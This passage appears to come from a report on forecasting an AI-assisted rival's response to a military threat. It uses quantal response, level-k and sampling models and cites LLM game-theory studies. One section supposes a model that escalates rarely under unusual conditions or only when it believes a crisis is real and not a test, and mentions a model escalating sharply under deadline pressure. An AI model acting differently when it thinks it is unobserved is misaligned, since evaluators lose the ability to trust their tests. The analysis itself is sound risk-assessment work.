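An analyst should also be careful when carrying λ from one task to another. Repeated choices reveal only the product of λ and utility, so if someone rewrote B's utilities as −30, −20 and −60, the same behaviour would give a λ of 0.1 instead of 1. The temperature setting also changes that product, so a model that looks noisy might have weak preferences, a high temperature, or both.

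The logit rule also assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on a third, an assumption that language models often violate. Under the rule with λ = 1, B is 2.7 times as likely to stand firm as to concede, whether or not it can also escalate. But Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the odds between the other two. An analyst who tests B's system with few options could therefore misjudge how often it would concede when given more.

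### When B thinks only a few steps ahead

Level-k reasoning attributes departures from equilibrium to limited foresight instead of noise. A level-0 player does not think about the other side. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that language models need a mix of these levels, not just random error, to reproduce how people play. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) combines the two ideas by estimating both a level of reasoning and a sensitivity to payoffs.

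In the threat example, suppose B loses 4 by standing firm if A carries out the threat and nothing if A is bluffing. A level-0 A decides by tossing a coin, so a level-1 B values standing firm at −2, as before, and stands firm. A level-2 B expects to face a level-1 A. If such an A would carry out the threat, standing firm is worth −4 to B, so B concedes and A gets 4. The threat then succeeds against a level-2 B, though it failed against a level-1 B with the same aims.

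A player's moves do not always reveal its level of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) show this in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* for a common bargaining game in which two players claim shares of a pool and get nothing if the claims exceed it. If a level-0 player claims 4 items out of 10, a level-1 player claims the other 6, and a level-2 player claims 4 again. An analyst who sees a claim of 4 cannot tell whether the player thought two steps ahead or not at all.

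Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed four games in which nearly every level of reasoning up to 10 leads to a different move. When they told the language models how deeply the opponent reasoned, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro made exactly the right move in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41 to 54 per cent, but it usually missed by a single level. These trials measure whether a model can reason to a given depth on request, not how deeply it would reason in a crisis.

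The models did much worse in some games when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 past moves. In one game, which rewards asking for slightly less than the opponent, they still made the right move in 81 to 91 per cent of trials. In another, where each side demands a share of 20 points and loses by demanding too much, they did so in under 3 per cent. The second game is closer to crisis bargaining, so a good score in the first would have been a poor guide to how these models bargain.

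A model's apparent reasoning level also depends on the decision process around it. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted reasoning levels to six older models in 15 games. Before some games, each player could discuss the rules and its strategy with another copy of the same model, acting as an adviser. This lowered GPT-4o's average level from 1.10 to 0.60 but raised DeepSeek-V3's from 0.66 to 0.95. Giving DeepSeek-V3 a full record of earlier rounds raised its level to 1.46. An analyst would therefore have to know what advice B's system receives and what record it has of past interactions.

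*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) directly compares quantal response and level-k reasoning. Six language models played a version of matching pennies in which one player, Row, gains by matching the other, Column. Row received eight times the base prize for a match on the first option, twice the base prize for a match on the second, and the base prize for a mismatch. In equilibrium, Row picks the first option half the time, however large its own prize, because Column could exploit any other mix.

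When they reasoned before answering, all six models picked the first option in at least 95 per cent of replies, much as people do. Quantal response equilibrium also predicts that Row will favour the larger prize, but never more than about 85 per cent of the time if both players have the same λ. Level-1 reasoning, in which Row expects Column to choose at random, fits better. It predicts that Row will always pick the first option, because that option pays 4.5 times the base prize on average, against 1.5 times for the second.

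However, the models' written reasoning did not look like level-1 thinking. In all 28 replies that Foster sampled from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium and then justified picking one option anyway. The difference matters when conditions change. When Foster offered the models a random number generator, which a level-1 player would have had no reason to use, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it in most decisions and played close to equilibrium.

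### Counting a language model's answers

An analyst can also forecast B's decision without a theory of its reasoning, by running the language model many times in the same scenario and counting how often it gives each answer. This captures position bias and other faults that a utility function misses, but it takes many runs when a rare answer would be very harmful. With 27 concessions, 72 refusals and 1 escalation in 100 runs, the threat is worth +0.16. With 26, 72 and 2, it is worth −0.08, so changing one run from a concession to an escalation reverses the advice.

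If the logit rule with λ = 1 gives the true probabilities, there is a 26 per cent chance that 100 runs contain no escalation. The analyst would need nearly 7,000 runs to be 95 per cent confident that a threat worth 0.08 is better than no threat. An analyst who already knew B's utilities and trusted the logit rule would need only about 300 runs to show that λ lies in the range where the threat is better, but that result would be unreliable if the rule were wrong.

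The measured frequencies of a model's answers predict its later answers to the same prompts. Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to find an opponent's best response, and the other half to test how much that response would earn. Against four of the six models, an opponent could earn 4 to 14 per cent more than in equilibrium, even when the models had a random number generator available.

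Frequencies that combine several prompts can hide how predictable a model is on any one of them. In a symmetric version of Foster's game, each model playing Row picked whichever option came first in at least 96 per cent of replies. Because Foster had listed each option first equally often, each model chose each option about half the time overall, which looks like the equilibrium. Affonso's finding that language models play matching pennies roughly at random might have the same explanation. In a crisis, B's system would receive one particular prompt, and a rival that knew the wording could predict the answer much better than the overall frequencies suggest.

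Rewording a prompt can also change how often a model makes a given choice. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, GPT-4o-mini bluffed with a low number 8 per cent of the time when the prompt told a story about claims and challenges, and 65 to 67 per cent of the time when the prompt gave only a formal description or the bare payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58 to 59 per cent of the time with all three prompts. The paper notes that only the first prompt used the word "bluff", so the story may not have caused the difference.

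The same paper shows why an analyst should read the raw answers before counting them. In the bluffing game, a limit on reply length left Kimi K2 with no visible answer in 1,274 of 1,280 moves, and the software silently recorded each one as the lowest possible claim. In an auction, the software replaced most of Kimi K2's answers with the equilibrium bid, so the model seemed perfectly rational when it had failed to respond. The paper's first version reported several of these errors as findings about strategy.

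### A rare second mode

A language model may follow one pattern almost all the time and a different one in unusual conditions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, for example, GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a deadline made defeat look certain. A mixture describes such behaviour by combining two sets of probabilities. If the second mode occurs with probability ε, then

*P*(response) = (1 − ε) × *P*<sub>usual</sub>(response) + ε × *P*<sub>second</sub>(response).

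Suppose B usually follows the logit rule with λ = 1, but with probability ε it is in the second mode and always escalates. The threat is then worth about 0.076 × (1 − ε) − 20ε to A. This falls to zero when ε is 0.38 per cent, so a hidden mode that appears about once in 260 crises cancels the gain.

The chance of seeing no second-mode run in *n* independent runs is (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε at 0.38 per cent, this drops below 5 per cent after about 790 runs. If A's analyst sees 790 runs and none is in the second mode, the analyst can rule out an ε of 0.38 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence.

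That calculation assumes the analyst can recognise the second mode. In this example B also escalates in 1.3 per cent of ordinary runs, so about 10 of the 790 would end in escalation anyway. If the two kinds of escalation look the same, the analyst has to distinguish a total rate of 1.7 per cent from the ordinary rate of 1.3 per cent. That would take nearly 7,000 runs, even if the analyst knew the ordinary rate exactly.

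The runs must also be independent and take place under conditions like the real ones, which is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose the analyst writes 79 prompts and runs each ten times. If the prompt alone determines whether the second mode appears, these 790 runs count as 79 independent tests, which can rule out only rates above 3.7 per cent. Jensen and colleagues treat each scenario, not each answer, as the unit of analysis because answers to the same scenario tend to be alike.

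A language model that recognises a test may behave differently in a real crisis. If the second mode appears only when the model believes the crisis is real, and it believes this in half the tests, only about 395 of the 790 runs could reveal that mode. The lowest rate that the analyst can rule out then doubles to about 0.76 per cent. If the model never believes a test is real, no number of runs would reveal the second mode.

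A's analyst also cannot test B's system directly, because B will not hand it over. A could test the commercial version of the same language model, but B may have retrained its copy, given it secret instructions and connected it to classified data. B may also replace the model before the crisis. The trigger might be a combination of conditions that nobody thought to test, such as a lost satellite link an hour before a deadline.

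A can often gain more by limiting the damage than by running more tests. If moving forces out of range beforehand cut A's loss from escalation to 10 instead of 20, for example, the threat would still be worthwhile if the second mode appeared in up to 2 per cent of crises. About 145 runs without the second mode would then be enough to rule out a higher rate, provided the runs resembled the real crisis.

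### The case for starting with the rational model

An analyst can start by treating B as an exact maximiser, even though AI-assisted decisions can go wrong in many ways. This requires only B's ranking of the three responses, which A might infer from B's public aims without access to B's AI system. A can also use the model to work out what would change B's decision. B prefers standing firm to conceding by 1 unit, so A has to make standing firm more than 1 unit worse or conceding more than 1 unit better.

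The rational model also predicts some behaviour surprisingly well, given that it uses no data on the player. In the paper's equilibrium for the bluffing game, players with a low number bluff two-thirds of the time. That figure predicted new plays by Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 about as well as a rate fitted to each AI model's own behaviour.

But the theory was wrong about when Claude Haiku would bluff. In that equilibrium a player bluffs with a 1 or a 2 but never with a 3. Claude Haiku bluffed half the time with a 1, 82 per cent of the time with a 2 and 88 per cent with a 3. An analyst could have used the theory to estimate the overall rate of bluffing, but would have done badly using it to judge whether a particular claim was a bluff.

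An analyst who can choose the level of reasoning, the rate of a second mode and λ can fit nearly any record of three responses. These parameters are therefore worth adding only if they predict new decisions better than the exact maximiser.

### From a forecast to a choice

The analyst should first establish whether the AI system only informs B's leaders or chooses for B. If it chooses for B, instructing it to value certain outcomes may not have the intended effect. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check this. The method fits a model's choices once with its preferences fixed at the intended values and once with them free to vary, then compares how well each version predicts new choices.

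The next step is to model the rest of the decision chain. Suppose B's language model follows the logit rule with λ = 1, but only advises a leader, who follows its advice 60 per cent of the time and otherwise decides alone. When deciding alone, the leader concedes 10 per cent of the time, stands firm 90 per cent of the time and never escalates. The threat is worth 0.08 against the model alone, −0.5 against the leader alone, and (0.6 × 0.08) − (0.4 × 0.5), or about −0.15, against the two together. The leader makes escalation less likely but also concedes less often than the model, so the threat is no longer worth making.

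To measure the AI system's part in the decision chain, the analyst should run each prompt repeatedly and vary the wording, the order of the options, the countries and the time pressure. Jensen and colleagues also recommend testing related subjects separately and checking whether the list of options leaves out answers a model would otherwise give. Reporting results for each framing as well as the average helps, because B's system will face only one framing.

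The analyst should then test the forecast on cases that were not used to fit it. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) judges a description of behaviour by whether it predicts unseen data and whether people can interpret it. A fair test holds back whole scenarios, because extra runs of a prompt already used in fitting are too easy to predict. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* applies a stricter test by carrying the estimates from one game to another without refitting them, recalculating only each action's value under the new rules. For the threat, the equivalent would be to estimate B's preferences and λ from trade disputes and then predict its choices in a border crisis.

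Several approaches will usually remain plausible even after a good test, so A should look for an action that does well under all of them. Suppose A has two alternatives to the plain threat. A harsher threat lowers B's utility for standing firm to −3.5. A threat with a concession attached raises B's utility for conceding to −1, but A then gets 3 instead of 4 if B concedes.

| How B chooses | Plain threat | Harsher threat | Threat with a concession |
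|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximiser | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Logit rule, λ = 1 | 0.08 | 1.45 | 1.82 |
| Logit rule, λ = 1, with a 1% chance of certain escalation | −0.12 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Logit rule, λ = 0.3 | −1.99 | −2.20 | −1.12 |

An analyst who modelled B only as an exact maximiser would recommend the harsher threat. But that threat is the worst choice in the table if B is very noisy, because it reduces the appeal of standing firm and so makes B more likely to escalate as well as to concede. The threat with a concession does better than the plain threat in every row, and is only 1 unit worse than the harsher threat if B is an exact maximiser.

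Whether A should make any threat depends on how likely it thinks the case in the last row is. Suppose A is sure that B follows the logit rule but doesn't know whether λ is 1 or 0.3. The plain threat is worth making only if the chance that λ is 0.3 is below about 4 per cent. The limit is about 40 per cent for the harsher threat and 62 per cent for the threat with a concession. If A cannot defend even a rough estimate of that chance and could not bear the loss from escalation, it should make no threat.
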